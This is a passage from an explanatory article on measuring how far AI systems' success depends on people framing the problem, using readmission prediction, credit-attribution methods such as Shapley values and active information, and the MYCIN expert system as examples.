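# Measuring how much AI competence depends on human problem framing

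## What it means for a human to frame a problem for a machine

Problem framing is the work of turning a situation into a task that a computer system can attempt. For example, a hospital manager may worry that too many patients come back soon after going home. To work on this problem, a computer needs a set of records, a question about each record that has a definite answer, and a rule for marking the answers. People supply these, mostly before the computer does anything.

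Claims about what artificial intelligence (AI) can do rest on human work, and the amount varies greatly between systems. Some observers put it very high. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni, in Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020), credited machines with only the "last mile". Testing such a claim requires agreeing on what the human part consists of and then finding a way to measure it. Predicting hospital readmission is a convenient example because it is a routine use of AI and the people who frame the problem have written down most of their choices.

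### Four kinds of choice

Problem selection is deciding which question is worth attempting and likely to be answerable. US lawmakers did much of the selecting for hospital readmissions. Since October 2012, Medicare, the federal health insurance scheme mainly for older people, has cut payments to hospitals whose patients return more often than expected after any of six conditions or procedures, including heart failure and pneumonia. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, sets out the rules in *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*. The penalty gave hospitals a reason to want predictions of readmissions.

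Representation is the vocabulary, data format or formal language in which people give the problem to the system. *Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example from Epic Systems, which makes health-record software. Curiosity is a model, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers that a training process fits to data. It takes in a patient's chart as a sequence of tokens, which are symbols from a fixed vocabulary of 14,704. Diagnoses, drugs and the passage of time all have tokens. Each numerical laboratory result goes into one of 30 buckets. The previous version had ten buckets of equal size, so a mildly raised value and a critically raised one could get the same token, and no amount of training could teach the model to distinguish them.

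Framing the problem also includes choosing the time window. American studies commonly use 30 days and British ones 28, according to *Unplanned readmission rates, length of hospital stay, mortality, and medical costs*, a Hong Kong study that also cites two statistical analyses in favour of 30. The choice affects which factors help predict readmission, as well as how many readmissions are counted. In *Predicting 7-day, 30-day and 60-day all-cause unplanned readmission*, researchers at a Sydney hospital found that length of stay helped predict readmission within 30 or 60 days but not within 7, while the patient's last ward and the time of discharge helped only with the 7-day forecast. They suggest that some early readmissions have different causes from later ones.

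A scaffold is the prompts, tools, memory and control code that people put around a model so it can work on a task. On its own, the model Curiosity only predicts the next event in a patient's chart. To forecast readmissions, Nagarathnam and colleagues wrapped it in code that simulates 80 possible futures from the moment of discharge, discards any that neither contain a readmission nor reach day 30, and calculates a probability from the rest.

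Other scaffolds let a model act, for instance by running code or opening files, and together the model and scaffold form an agent. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent as a compound software system that contains one or more models and takes actions in an environment. In the experiments of *DoctorAgents* (2026), people decided which intensive-care patients to include, which observations to use and what to predict (a return to intensive care within seven days). The agents then worked out how to process the records. People thus handed over part of the representation but still set the question and defined a correct answer.

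Reward design covers the reward function (the rule that scores a system's behaviour during training or search) and the evaluator (the program or person that judges whether an output is a success). Somebody has to define the right answer, which in predicting hospital readmission means deciding which returns count. CMS counts unplanned returns. Nagarathnam and colleagues leave out returns within 24 hours, which often reflect transfers between hospitals or mistaken discharge entries. The records behind *A Machine Learning Approach for Predicting 30-Day Hospital Readmission*, a study of patients with diabetes, do not separate planned stays from unplanned ones, so a patient who returns for a scheduled operation counts the same as one who collapses at home.

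Somebody also has to decide how to weigh mistakes. In the diabetes data, 88.84% of hospital stays had no readmission within 30 days, so a program that always answers "no" is right that often but identifies no readmissions. Researchers therefore often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen patient who came back has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Curiosity reaches 0.799 for adult readmissions, against 0.719 for a comparison model trained on that task alone.

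A system can predict its target accurately and still work badly if people chose the wrong target. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used algorithm for finding patients who need extra help. Its makers had set it to predict the cost of care instead of illness. Because access to care was unequal, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

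The four kinds of choice overlap. The 30-day window, for example, could also be classed as part of the question or part of the scoring rule. Other writers divide the choices differently. Zhang (2021), in *Problem Learning*, lists six components of a machine-learning pipeline (problem, representation, model, loss, optimizer and metric), and Pat Langley counted five points of human intervention in programs for scientific discovery. For measurement, counting each choice once matters more than how the choices are grouped.

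People also don't make these choices in a fixed order. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists, seven of them in healthcare, about how they pick a target variable, the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. The interviewees mostly began with the data they had, tried a target, and replaced it if it predicted badly. One continued a project only if the model reached an AUROC of 0.7. Another chose cardiovascular over kidney outcomes of diabetes, accepting lower validity for better predictive performance. So a reported success may be the result of people searching over possible problems, and the final score doesn't record the targets they dropped.

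### Well-structured and ill-structured problems

The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon gave the classic account of what framing produces. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, called a problem well structured to the extent that it meets these conditions:

1. There is a definite test for any proposed solution, and a machine can carry out the test.
2. At least one problem space, a formal description of possible states, can represent the starting point, the goal and every state the solver might reach or consider on the way.
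3. The space can represent the legal moves, and also moves that the solver might consider without their being legal.
4. One or more such spaces can represent any knowledge that the solver can acquire about the problem.
5. If the solver acts on the outside world, the space reflects the laws of that world with complete accuracy.
6. All of this takes only practicable amounts of computation and search.

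An ill-structured problem (ISP) fails at least one of the conditions for a well-structured problem (WSP). Designing a house fails almost all of them, since the architect starts with no definite test for a solution and no closed list of materials or shapes. Choosing a single chess move may be well structured, but a whole game is not, because each reply from the opponent changes the problem. Simon concluded that "there are no WSPs, only ISPs that have been formalized for problem solvers".

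CMS wants to reduce *avoidable* readmissions, but there is no mechanical test for which readmissions were avoidable. Converting that goal into "Will this patient have an unplanned hospital stay within 30 days?" provides a test but changes the question. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, concluded from their study of applied data science projects that making a goal fit the methods always alters the goal somewhat. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, had already gone further, arguing that social policy problems are "wicked" and have no definitive description. If they are right, a hospital can never finish framing its readmission problem, and every version that a machine can use leaves something out.

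Simon was more hopeful. He described an architect as working on one small, well-structured problem at a time, while memory keeps supplying new constraints and goals that change the problem. He thought a program with enough stored knowledge could do the same without any new kind of mechanism. Some critics held that the real problem solving lies in the framing. Simon and Allen Newell argued that, if so, a person facing a series of similar tasks would have a problem only with the first, because the same framing would serve for the rest. Yet Simon granted that much of the effort goes into structuring problems and only a fraction into solving them afterwards. The argument he made with Newell shows that problem solving involves more than framing, but how much depends on framing is an empirical question, and the answer can differ between systems.

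### Capability, framing dependence and autonomy

Capability is what a system can do under the best framing available. Framing dependence is how far its performance falls when people remove their framing or replace it with a stated default:

framing dependence = score with the best framing − score with the default framing

Suppose two readmission models both reach an AUROC of 0.80 on the same benchmark, a fixed set of test cases with a fixed scoring rule. Engineers then give each model the hospital's raw records and a one-sentence request. One drops to 0.77 and the other to 0.55, so their framing dependence is 0.03 and 0.25 respectively, even though their capability is equal. Benchmark scores alone would not show this difference.

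To find out which part of the framing matters, researchers need an ablation, in which they remove one component and measure how far performance falls. An engineer might delete the laboratory results, or cut the number of simulated futures from 80 to 1. In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) did something close to the latter by varying the number of simulations for Comet, Curiosity's predecessor, on three groups of clinical tasks. Performance rose steadily with more simulations, with the gains flattening to varying degrees from about 64. The model was the same throughout, so the gain came from the code and computing time around it.

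Autonomy is a separate matter from problem framing. It concerns which decisions a system makes without a person, whether because it is able to or because its designers allow it. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, so a highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, compare this to an employee who could do a job alone but still has to seek approval. A program that scores every discharged patient overnight and alerts a nurse, all unsupervised, is highly autonomous, even though people may have framed every part of its task.

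Evaluations often blur the distinction. Most tests of agent autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). Records of actual use are better evidence. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) reports that in the company's own use of Claude Code, its programming agent, success on the hardest tasks doubled from August to December while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic concluded that its models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. But a count of interventions leaves out what people did before the session began, such as choosing the task and deciding how to describe it, so it can't be used to measure how much an agent depends on human framing.

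### Framing once and framing every time

People can frame each task separately, or they can frame a system once and use it for many tasks. Clinical prediction has mostly followed the first approach. Waxler and colleagues write that even with a database covering 300 million patients, answering each clinical question has meant defining a group of patients, engineering the input data and running a statistical analysis. They trained a model, Comet, on 115 billion medical events and tested it on 78 tasks without further training. It generally matched or beat models built for the individual tasks.

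People can have very little left to frame for each task. *Reinforcement Learning over Patient Trajectories for Clinical Reasoning in EHR Foundation Models* (2026) reduces a clinical prediction task to a choice of starting event, target event and time horizon. For readmission, these are discharge, a new admission and 30 days.

The one-off choices still limit every later question, though. Curiosity could not forecast deaths until its makers added a token for recorded deaths in the current version. The previous version also covered only the 10,000 most common procedures, which left out stem cell transplants, and it included no child patients. A clinician could not have made up for these gaps by asking better questions.

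This pattern goes much further in general language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and answer requests in ordinary words. A user may frame a task in one sentence, but people have already chosen the training text, the method of splitting it into tokens, the objective of predicting the next token, and the standards for a good answer in later training.

"The human share" is ambiguous because it depends on which framing work is counted. If people spend *F* hours framing a general system and *f* hours framing each new task, human framing per task is *f* + *F*/*N* hours, where *N* is the number of tasks. With invented values of 10,000 hours for *F* and 2 hours for *f*, this is about 130 hours per task if people use the system on 78 tasks, and 3 hours if they use it on 10,000. Somebody who counts only the work on the task at hand would report 2 hours in both cases. All of these figures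 are correct, so a statement about the human share has a definite meaning only if it specifies whether it covers this task, this system, or everything that went into building the system.

### Why forecasters need to know

People who forecast AI progress often treat success on one problem as evidence about others. That evidence is weak if the success depended on framing that people did for that one problem, because someone has to frame the next problem too and may not manage it. Framing that is done once and reused across problems is more encouraging because it takes little extra work, but the results still vary. For patients with high blood fats, Comet scored below purpose-built models on every diagnosis it had to predict, and Waxler and colleagues could not explain why.

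Readmission has been hard to predict. The medical prediction system in *MedJev* (2026) reached an AUROC of 0.926 for deaths in hospital but only 0.65 to 0.69 for 30-day readmission. Models trained specifically on readmission scored in the same range, which suggests that the records held little information about who would return. *Role-Specialized Mixture-of-Agents with Open-Weight LLMs for Clinical Prediction* (2026) reports a similar failure. For mortality, the system's final probabilities correlated with the evidence its agents drew from each patient's record, at 0.33 and 0.56 in two datasets. For readmission, the correlations were −0.02 and 0.07, and the agents defaulted to the average readmission rate.

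Such systems may need better records. *Human-Guided Agentic AI for Multimodal Clinical Prediction* (2026) cites AUROCs above 0.90 for 30-day readmission among elderly patients, from methods that combine coded records with doctors' notes and vital signs. The patients and models differ across these studies, so the gap between 0.65 and 0.90 doesn't cleanly measure the effect of framing, but it does show how much can vary under one task name. A forecaster who expects the higher figure at the next hospital is assuming that it has the notes, the vital signs and somebody who knows to use them.

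## How a human share of the credit can be calculated

The simplest way to find the human share of a success is to ask someone who took part, as when the AI researcher Douglas Lenat split the credit for a win 60/40 between himself and his program EURISKO. But a remembered share partly reflects attitudes to machines as well as the work done. In *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, He, Houde and Weisz (2025) asked 155 knowledge workers to imagine writing a text at a large technology company with a partner, which was a human colleague for some participants and an AI system for the rest. Participants gave the AI less credit than the human for equivalent contributions.

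Researchers can calculate a human share of the credit, or something close to one, by removing contributors, counting information, adjusting the score for what developers supplied, or adding up time and money. These methods measure different things and can give very different numbers for the same project.

### Removing a contributor

Suppose an expert and a machine work together on a set of problems. Let V(S) be the percentage of problems they solve when the set S of contributions is present. To measure it, engineers replace the expert's framing with a default, such as a one-sentence request, or replace the machine with a crude solver, such as a program that guesses. Some invented results:

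| Framing | Solver | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Crude | 0% |
| Expert's | Crude | 10% |
| Default | Machine | 5% |
| Expert's | Machine | 80% |

Removing the expert loses 75 of the 80 points (about 94%), and removing the machine loses 70 (about 88%). These shares add up to about 181% because 65 of the points appear only when both are present, so both losses include them.

Removing one contribution at a time can also give totals that are far too low. If the expert's hint alone or the machine's own search tool alone is enough to reach 80%, removing either one doesn't lower the score, so both measured shares are zero.

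The losses are still useful if nobody treats them as shares of the credit. The 75-point loss measures how much the machine depends on human framing, and a forecaster can use it to estimate how the machine would do without the expert.

Percentage losses should also be measured from a sensible baseline. The previous section described an imaginary readmission model whose AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.55 without expert framing. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, so the model's advantage over chance fell from 0.30 to 0.05, a loss of 83%. Measured from zero, the same drop is only 31%.

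### Dividing the joint result

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint result so that the parts add up to the whole. A contributor's Shapley value is the value it adds, averaged over every order in which the contributors could join. With two contributors there are two orders:

| Order | Human adds | Machine adds |
|---|---|---|
| Human joins first | 10 | 70 |
| Machine joins first | 75 | 5 |
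| Average (Shapley value) | 42.5 | 37.5 |

The values add up to 80, and the human share is 53%. For *n* contributors, the Shapley value of contributor *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (*n* − |S| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ V(S with *i*) − V(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out *i*, and |S| is the number of contributors in S. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before *i*.

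The method's appeal is that it is the only one that meets four conditions, which Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *It Pays to Brag?*, set out as follows:

- Efficiency: the credits add up to the total value.
- Nullity: a contributor who never adds anything gets nothing.
- Symmetry: two contributors who add the same amount in every combination get the same credit.
- Additivity: the credit for two results together is the sum of the credits for each.

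When there are only two parties, symmetry strongly affects how the credit is divided. The human gets the 10 points available without the machine, the machine gets the 5 available without the human, and they split the other 65 equally. Most of the credit in this example is therefore divided by convention, since nothing in the experiment shows that half of those 65 points belong to each side.

Doron-Arad and Mossel also studied whether credit for a result should depend on other ways of getting it. In 1735 Euler used Newton's identities to find the sum of 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on. There is now a simple geometric proof that uses the Pythagorean theorem. They proved that any rule satisfying efficiency and additivity must base credit only on the values for the route that Euler took, so it cannot give Pythagoras credit for Euler's result. The same holds if additivity is replaced by a weaker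 version.

People often say of an AI success that the machine would have succeeded anyway by another route. Under the Shapley rule, this possibility can affect the division of credit only by changing the V(S) figures. Engineers measuring V(machine) should therefore let the machine look for its own route instead of making it follow the expert's method without the expert's help.

The same proof suggests that rewarding people by their share could discourage more valuable work. In Doron-Arad and Mossel's example, a creator can either do something small alone or build on another person's work to produce something far more valuable. Rules that meet their fairness conditions give the creator full credit for the small result and none for the large one. An engineer paid according to such a share would have a reason to keep systems dependent on the engineer.

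Shapley values also require many measurements, because they need a result for every combination of contributors. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses them for three AI agents answering medical questions, where V(S) is the score that each subset of agents gets from a marking scheme. Three agents have eight subsets, but separating the four kinds of human framing from the machine would mean five contributors and 32 conditions. Some would be hard to define, such as one with a reward function but no selected problem. The medical agents worked on separate subproblems and did not affect each other, which made them much easier to study than an expert and a machine that achieve little apart.

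The human share also depends on how the analyst groups the contributions. Suppose the system scores 80 if the machine and all four kinds of framing are present, and otherwise 0. If the analyst treats the framing as one contribution, the human side gets 40 points. If the analyst treats it as four, each of the five contributors gets 16 and the human side gets 64, even though the project is the same. One remedy is to divide the total between people and machine first, and then divide the human part.

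Finally, V(S) is a success rate, so measuring it requires repeated attempts. With 100 attempts in each of the four conditions above, the human's 42.5 has a standard error of about 2.7 points. A famous discovery can't be rerun with the same scientists because they already know the answer, so its V(S) figures are guesses, and the Shapley value calculated from them is no more reliable.

### What replaces the human

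All of these results depend on the default framing used in place of the expert's. The next table changes only that default. For simplicity, it assumes that the crude solver always scores 0 without the expert.

| What replaces the expert | Machine's score with it | Loss without the expert | Expert's Shapley value | Machine's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing at all | 0 | 80 | 45 | 35 |
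| One-sentence request | 5 | 75 | 42.5 | 37.5 |
| A novice | 40 | 40 | 25 | 55 |
| Another AI | 70 | 10 | 10 | 70 |

The expert's share falls from 56% in the first row to about 13% in the last, even though the expert and the machine did the same things in each case.

Comparing human framing with no framing at all is the least informative option, because a machine without a task solves no problems and so every system looks totally dependent on people. Framing by a novice is a sensible baseline for a hospital deciding whether to hire a specialist. Framing by another AI is closer to the comparison a forecaster needs, although people may have influenced that framing too, by telling the AI what a good problem description looks like.

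The default for the machine matters just as much. If engineers use last year's model as the default instead of a crude solver, and that model scores 60 with the expert's framing and 0 without it, then removing the new machine loses only 20 points. The Shapley values become 67.5 for the expert and 12.5 for the machine. A company can credit its new model with either 12.5 or 37.5 points, depending on which default it picks. A human share without a stated default is close to meaningless, and it is better to report results for several defaults.

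### Counting the information in a prompt

Another approach is to measure how much of the output came from the human input. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, did this for text. They started from the idea that an unlikely text carries more information than a likely one. If a language model produces the text *y* with probability p(*y*) when it has no prompt, the information in the text is

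I(*y*) = −log p(*y*)

A good prompt *x* makes the text less surprising. The information that remains is I(*y*|*x*) = −log p(*y*|*x*), and the difference between the two is the mutual information, the part of the text's information that the prompt accounts for. Human contribution is this part divided by the whole:

human contribution = [ I(*y*) − I(*y*|*x*) ] / I(*y*)

For example, a poem might have a probability of 1 in 2⁴⁰⁰ without a prompt and 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ with one. The poem then contains 400 bits of information and the prompt accounts for 300 of them, so the human contribution is 75%.

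To test the measure, Xie and colleagues took 2,000 texts from each of four domains: paper abstracts, news articles, patent abstracts and poems. They had language models polish the full text, then write new versions from a summary, from a title, and (except for poems) from a subject of a few words. In every domain, the measured human contribution generally fell as the models received less material.

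Human annotators then chose which example in each of 1,500 pairs had more human contribution, and they agreed with the measure 95.93% of the time. This evidence is weak for two reasons. Every pair had scores at least 0.1 apart, so the closest comparisons were left out. The instructions also told the annotators to judge human contribution as the ratio of information in the human input to information in the output. They were checking whether the formula matched its own definition, so their agreement can't show that the definition is a good one.

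The researchers also applied the measure to real conversations with ChatGPT. A request to edit a text scored 92.86%, and a request for creative writing scored 16.14%.

Often nobody has kept the prompt, in which case Xie and colleagues estimate the smallest human contribution that could plausibly have led to the text. They assume that the missing prompt made the text fairly likely, with an average surprise of at most 0.5496 per token for the model Llama-3. If a text of 200 tokens has a total surprise of 400 without the prompt, at most 110 would remain with it, so a person must have supplied at least 290, or 72.5%. These estimates agreed with the annotators on 92.87% of pairs. Some were below zero, which the researchers interpret as little or no necessary human contribution.

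The measure gives some odd results if it is read as a measure of credit. The human contribution fell when the researchers asked for longer texts from the same title, and also when they raised the model's temperature, a setting that makes its output more random, although the person had done the same work. A person who tells the model to repeat a text word for word gets close to 100%. The formula leaves out anything done after the model has written a text, so a person who reads fifty drafts and picks the only good one gets no credit for picking it. Xie and colleagues warn against equating informational contribution with creativity or originality.

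The formula's most serious gap for problem framing is that it doesn't account for whether the AI succeeds. Two prompts of the same kind can get the same score even if one leads to a correct proof and the other to a wrong one.

### Active information

Active information does include success. It compares the probability *p* that a blind search finds a solution with the probability *q* that an assisted search finds one:

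active information = log₂(*q*/*p*)

If help raises the chance of success from 1 in 2²⁰ (about one in a million) to 1 in 2, the active information is 19 bits. *The Famine of Forte* (2016) compares the assisted search to an equally successful blind search through a much smaller space, which in this case has two candidates instead of about a million.

*Conservation of Information in Search* (Dembski and Marks, 2009) uses the example of a lock with five wheels, each numbered from 0 to 9. Eight different guesses have an 8 in 100,000 chance of opening it, or 13.6 bits of difficulty. If a person knows that all the digits are even, only 3,125 combinations remain, and the difficulty drops to 8.61 bits. The difference, 5.00 bits, is the hint's active information. A false hint has negative active information because it makes the search worse than guessing without it.

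This measure seems well suited to measuring human framing, and Dembski and Marks attribute the information in a successful search to "the action of the programmer". However, they devised it to argue for intelligent design (ID), the claim that a designer, and not unguided evolution alone, must account for living things. Dembski (2009), in *New Peer-Reviewed Pro-ID Article in Mainstream Math/Eng Literature*, presented the paper as pro-ID. The argument is that evolution finds well-adapted organisms far more often than blind search would, so it must have received information from outside.

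Critics mostly accept the mathematics but reject what its inventors infer from it. *A peer-reviewed article that supports ID . . . or something else* (Felsenstein, 2009) discusses a program by Richard Dawkins that starts with random letters and evolves the phrase "Methinks it is like a weasel". Random typing would take about 10⁴⁰ tries and one version of the program takes about 728, a difference of about 124 bits. Felsenstein, a biologist, argued that those bits need not come from a designer, because they can lie in the structure of the problem. In nature, a small genetic change usually has a small effect. Natural selection can exploit this regularity, which may follow from ordinary physics.

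Critics also dispute the baseline. Blind search treats every possibility as equally likely, but, as the headline of The Panda's Thumb's *Häggström* (2007) puts it, "Uniform distribution is a model assumption". In The Panda's Thumb's *Why ID Advocates Downplay Our Disagreement With Them* (2015), Felsenstein added that the average search in Dembski and Marks's theorems does badly only because the average includes absurd searches, such as ones that prefer less fit organisms; beating that average is therefore not difficult. In *Comments on Dembski-Marks's "active information"*, Tellgren (2007) pointed out that the measure is just a ratio of probabilities that its inventors converted to a logarithm and renamed "information".

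These objections don't make the formula useless, but they limit what it can show about people. Active information measures everything that made a search better than blind guessing, whoever or whatever supplied it. That includes computing power, so a company could add active information to a search by renting more computers. Dembski and Marks calculate that two random guesses have one bit more than a single guess, and 1,024 guesses have ten bits more.

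Engineers can isolate the expert's part by using the machine with default framing as the baseline, since Dembski and Marks allow baselines other than blind search. In the earlier example, the expert raises the success rate from 5% to 80%, a gain of log₂(80/5) = 4 bits. But this is the removal method on a different scale, and it depends just as much on the default. It also fails if the machine never succeeds with the default framing, because the formula then divides by zero. If success is rare but possible, engineers need many runs to estimate its rate. *Assessing, testing and estimating the amount of fine-tuning* (2022) provides statistical methods for this when repeated, independent results are available.

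### Why bits don't measure value

The same amount of active information can make a large practical difference or almost none. Raising the chance of success from 5% to 80% is a gain of 4 bits, and so is raising it from one in a million to 16 in a million, which would help hardly anyone.

The number of bits in a prompt is an even worse guide. The question "Can we predict illness directly instead of using medical costs?" has ten words, or 62 letters and spaces. At 4.05 bits per character, a figure that Dembski and Marks give for English based on letter frequencies, it contains about 250 bits. A 500-word prompt about the layout of a report contains about 12,000. Yet asking the short question could have led the makers of the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied to choose a better target. The long prompt would have improved the layout of the hospital's report, but the report would still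 have been about the wrong patients.

Information measures are suited to tracing where the content of a text came from. They are a poor way to measure problem selection, because people can often state a problem in one sentence even when choosing it took years of learning.

### Adjusting the score for what developers supplied

One can also ask how impressive a system's score is after allowing for the help it had, instead of dividing the credit. Chollet (2019) argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that developers can give a system almost any level of skill on a known task through priors (knowledge built in from the start) or experience (training data or practice).

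Evans's 1960s program ANALOGY solved a kind of geometric puzzle found in intelligence tests. In Chollet's view, developers who program such solutions have solved the test themselves. Developers can also produce skill by supplying experience. A program that only stores situations and looks up the nearest match can master any video game if its developers can generate unlimited examples. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, beat top players after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play, but ordinary players found ways to beat it reliably within days of its public release.

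Chollet distinguishes two kinds of generalization. System-centric generalization is the ability to handle situations that are new to the system, while developer-aware generalization requires that they also be new to its developers. Suppose an engineer studies 1,000 hospital records and writes rules for predicting readmission. The program has never processed a record, so all 1,000 are new to it under the system-centric definition. They are not new under the developer-aware definition, because the engineer counts as part of the system. The developer-aware definition is better for measuring dependence on human framing.

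Chollet then defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, given its priors, its experience and how much the tasks require it to generalize. If two systems have similar priors and similar amounts of practice, the one that ends up with more skill is more intelligent. A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that this definition covers everything people mean by intelligence. The speaker may be right, but researchers studying human framing can adjust for priors and experience without accepting the definition.

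Calculating the adjustment is much harder. Chollet's formal version uses algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of symbols. No general procedure can calculate that length, so in practice nobody can work out the exact adjustment for a real system. It is also hard to say what should count as a prior for a language model, because the vast amount of human writing it was trained on may include an explanation of how to frame the test problem.

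Chollet's practical answer is a benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Neither the system nor its developers should know the test tasks in advance, which limits how much developers can do for a particular puzzle. The puzzles rely only on basic knowledge that people seem to have from birth or early childhood, about objects, agents with goals, small numbers and simple geometry. People still choose the puzzles, present them as grids and decide which answers are correct. ARC holds most of this framing constant so that systems can be compared fairly, but it doesn't test whether a system could have done the framing itself.

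In *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress* (2018), Fernando Martínez-Plumed, Shahar Avin and colleagues argued that reports of AI progress concentrate on performance and neglect the resources behind it, including data, expert knowledge, human oversight, software, computing power and development time. They proposed asking whether a new system extends the Pareto frontier, the set of systems that no other system beats on one dimension without being worse on another. They did not combine the dimensions into one number, because users value them differently.

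For example, suppose system A solves 80% of problems with 100 hours of expert work, B solves 78% with 2 hours, and C solves 75% with 50 hours. B extends the frontier, even though A scores higher, because no other system does so well with so little help. C doesn't extend it, since B solves more problems with less help. A ranking by score alone would put A first and hide how little help B needed. The weakness of this method is that it needs figures that developers may never have recorded, and expert knowledge is especially hard to quantify.

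### Shares of time, cost and interventions

Time is easier to record than knowledge. If a person spends 2 hours on a project and the machine runs for 8, the human share of the time is 20%. But a computer twice as fast would cut the machine's time to 4 hours and raise the human share to 33%, although the person is doing the same work. Cost shares change with prices in the same way. If the person's work costs $200 and the computing costs $50, the human share is 80%. If the price of computing halves, the human share rises to 89%.

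So a time share is a bad measure of credit, though it is a good measure of how much human work delays a project. If the 2 hours of human work and the 8 hours of machine work happen one after the other, even an infinitely fast machine can only cut the project from 10 hours to 2, a fivefold speed-up. Any further speed-up requires reducing the human time. Forecasters who want to know how much AI could speed up research need the time share more than they need a Shapley value.

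Counting human interventions is easier still, but it leaves out the work people do before a session and gives "carry on" the same weight as "you are solving the wrong problem." Scales that rank systems by autonomy avoid this false precision, but a rank does not show what share of the credit belongs to the human.

More detailed records make the human share easier to calculate. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) describes a method by Kim and colleagues that divides a joint project into goals and requirements and traces who influenced each one through the conversation. Their findings suggest that AI may have little influence on the overall direction but more on detailed requirements and small decisions, which users don't always notice. These influences would be hard to separate from the finished work alone. But *When No One Owns the Judgment* also points out that even a full record can't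 settle who is responsible when a judgment that AI helped to shape causes harm.

### Which method answers which question

| Question | Method | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much worse would the system do without this framing? | Removal or substitution | Success rates with the framing and with a stated default | The losses are not shares, and they depend on the default |
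| How can people and machine divide the credit for a joint result? | Shapley value | Success rates for every combination of contributors | Depends on the defaults and the grouping, and one-off successes give no rates |
| How much of a text's information came from the prompt? | Xie and colleagues' measure | The text, the prompt and a model's probabilities | Ignores success, value and the selection of outputs |
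| By what factor did help improve the odds? | Active information | Success probabilities with and without help | Doesn't identify who or what supplied the help |
| How well does a system learn, given what it started with? | Chollet's measure | Priors, experience and difficulty of generalization | Nobody can calculate it exactly |
| Does a system achieve more for the same costs? | Martínez-Plumed and colleagues' frontier | Performance and a figure for each cost | Developers often don't record the costs |
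| How far do people limit the speed or price of the work? | Shares of time or cost | Work logs and prices | Changes with computer speed and prices |
| How often does a person step in? | Count of interventions | A record of the session | Treats trivial and decisive interventions alike |

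## What people supplied to expert systems

An expert system is a program that reasons with rules that people have written down from specialists' knowledge. They were common in the 1970s and 1980s. Expert systems suit the removal method unusually well because their builders stored this knowledge separately from the code that used it. Researchers could count the rules, remove them and see what the program could still do.

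The best-documented example is MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University began in the early 1970s to advise doctors on choosing antibiotics. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe's book about the project, describes how the group selected this problem. They first planned a program that would check prescriptions and warn about bad ones, but it would have needed data from three separate computers, so they settled on a program that a doctor could consult at a terminal. They also had evidence that doctors needed such advice. When experts reviewed the antibiotic treatment of 340 patients at a community hospital, they judged only 13% of the decisions rational.

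### One rule in a consultation

MYCIN had two main parts. The knowledge base held medical facts and, eventually, about 500 rules. The inference engine was the general code that decided which rules to try and worked out what followed from them. Van Melle prints a typical rule, RULE036, in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*. In plain English, if an organism is Gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and anaerobic (able to live without oxygen), there is suggestive evidence (strength 0.6) that it is *Bacteroides*.

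The 0.6 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). It expresses a specialist's confidence in the rule. In a consultation, the engine uses the rule like this:

1. It starts from the goal of identifying the organism and retrieves every rule that draws a conclusion about identity, including RULE036.
2. It checks the rule's conditions. In van Melle's sample consultation, the patient is a 55-year-old man with an unidentified organism in his blood. The doctor types "NEG" for the stain and "ROD" for the shape, which satisfies two of the three conditions.
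3. For the third condition, it looks for other rules that could establish whether the organism is anaerobic. If they fail, it asks the doctor. If the doctor doesn't know, it ignores RULE036.
4. Suppose the doctor answers "anaerobic" with a certainty of 0.8. The engine takes the lowest certainty among the three conditions and multiplies it by the rule's own, which gives 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 in favour of *Bacteroides*.
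5. It combines this with the evidence from other rules, then looks for drugs that cover the likely organisms.

This method of working from a goal back to the data is called backward chaining. In the sample case, MYCIN recommended gentamicin to cover four possible organisms. *Bacteroides* was not one of them, so RULE036 did not determine the treatment.

Before step 1, a specialist had picked out three properties as relevant and put a number on the conclusion. A programmer had then translated the specialist's English into the programming language Lisp. Someone who interviews specialists and translates their knowledge this way is called a knowledge engineer. The group had considered using a network of linked facts, but chose rules partly because the doctors on the team found chains of rules easier to understand and criticize. During the consultation, somebody also had to look at a slide and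 describe what was on it as "ROD".

### MYCIN against the doctors

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared MYCIN with doctors on ten difficult cases of meningitis. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods or its meningitis rules chose the cases from hospital records. The researchers wrote a detailed summary of each case and gave it to MYCIN, five Stanford specialists in infectious diseases, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. Including the treatment the patient had actually received, there were ten prescriptions per case.

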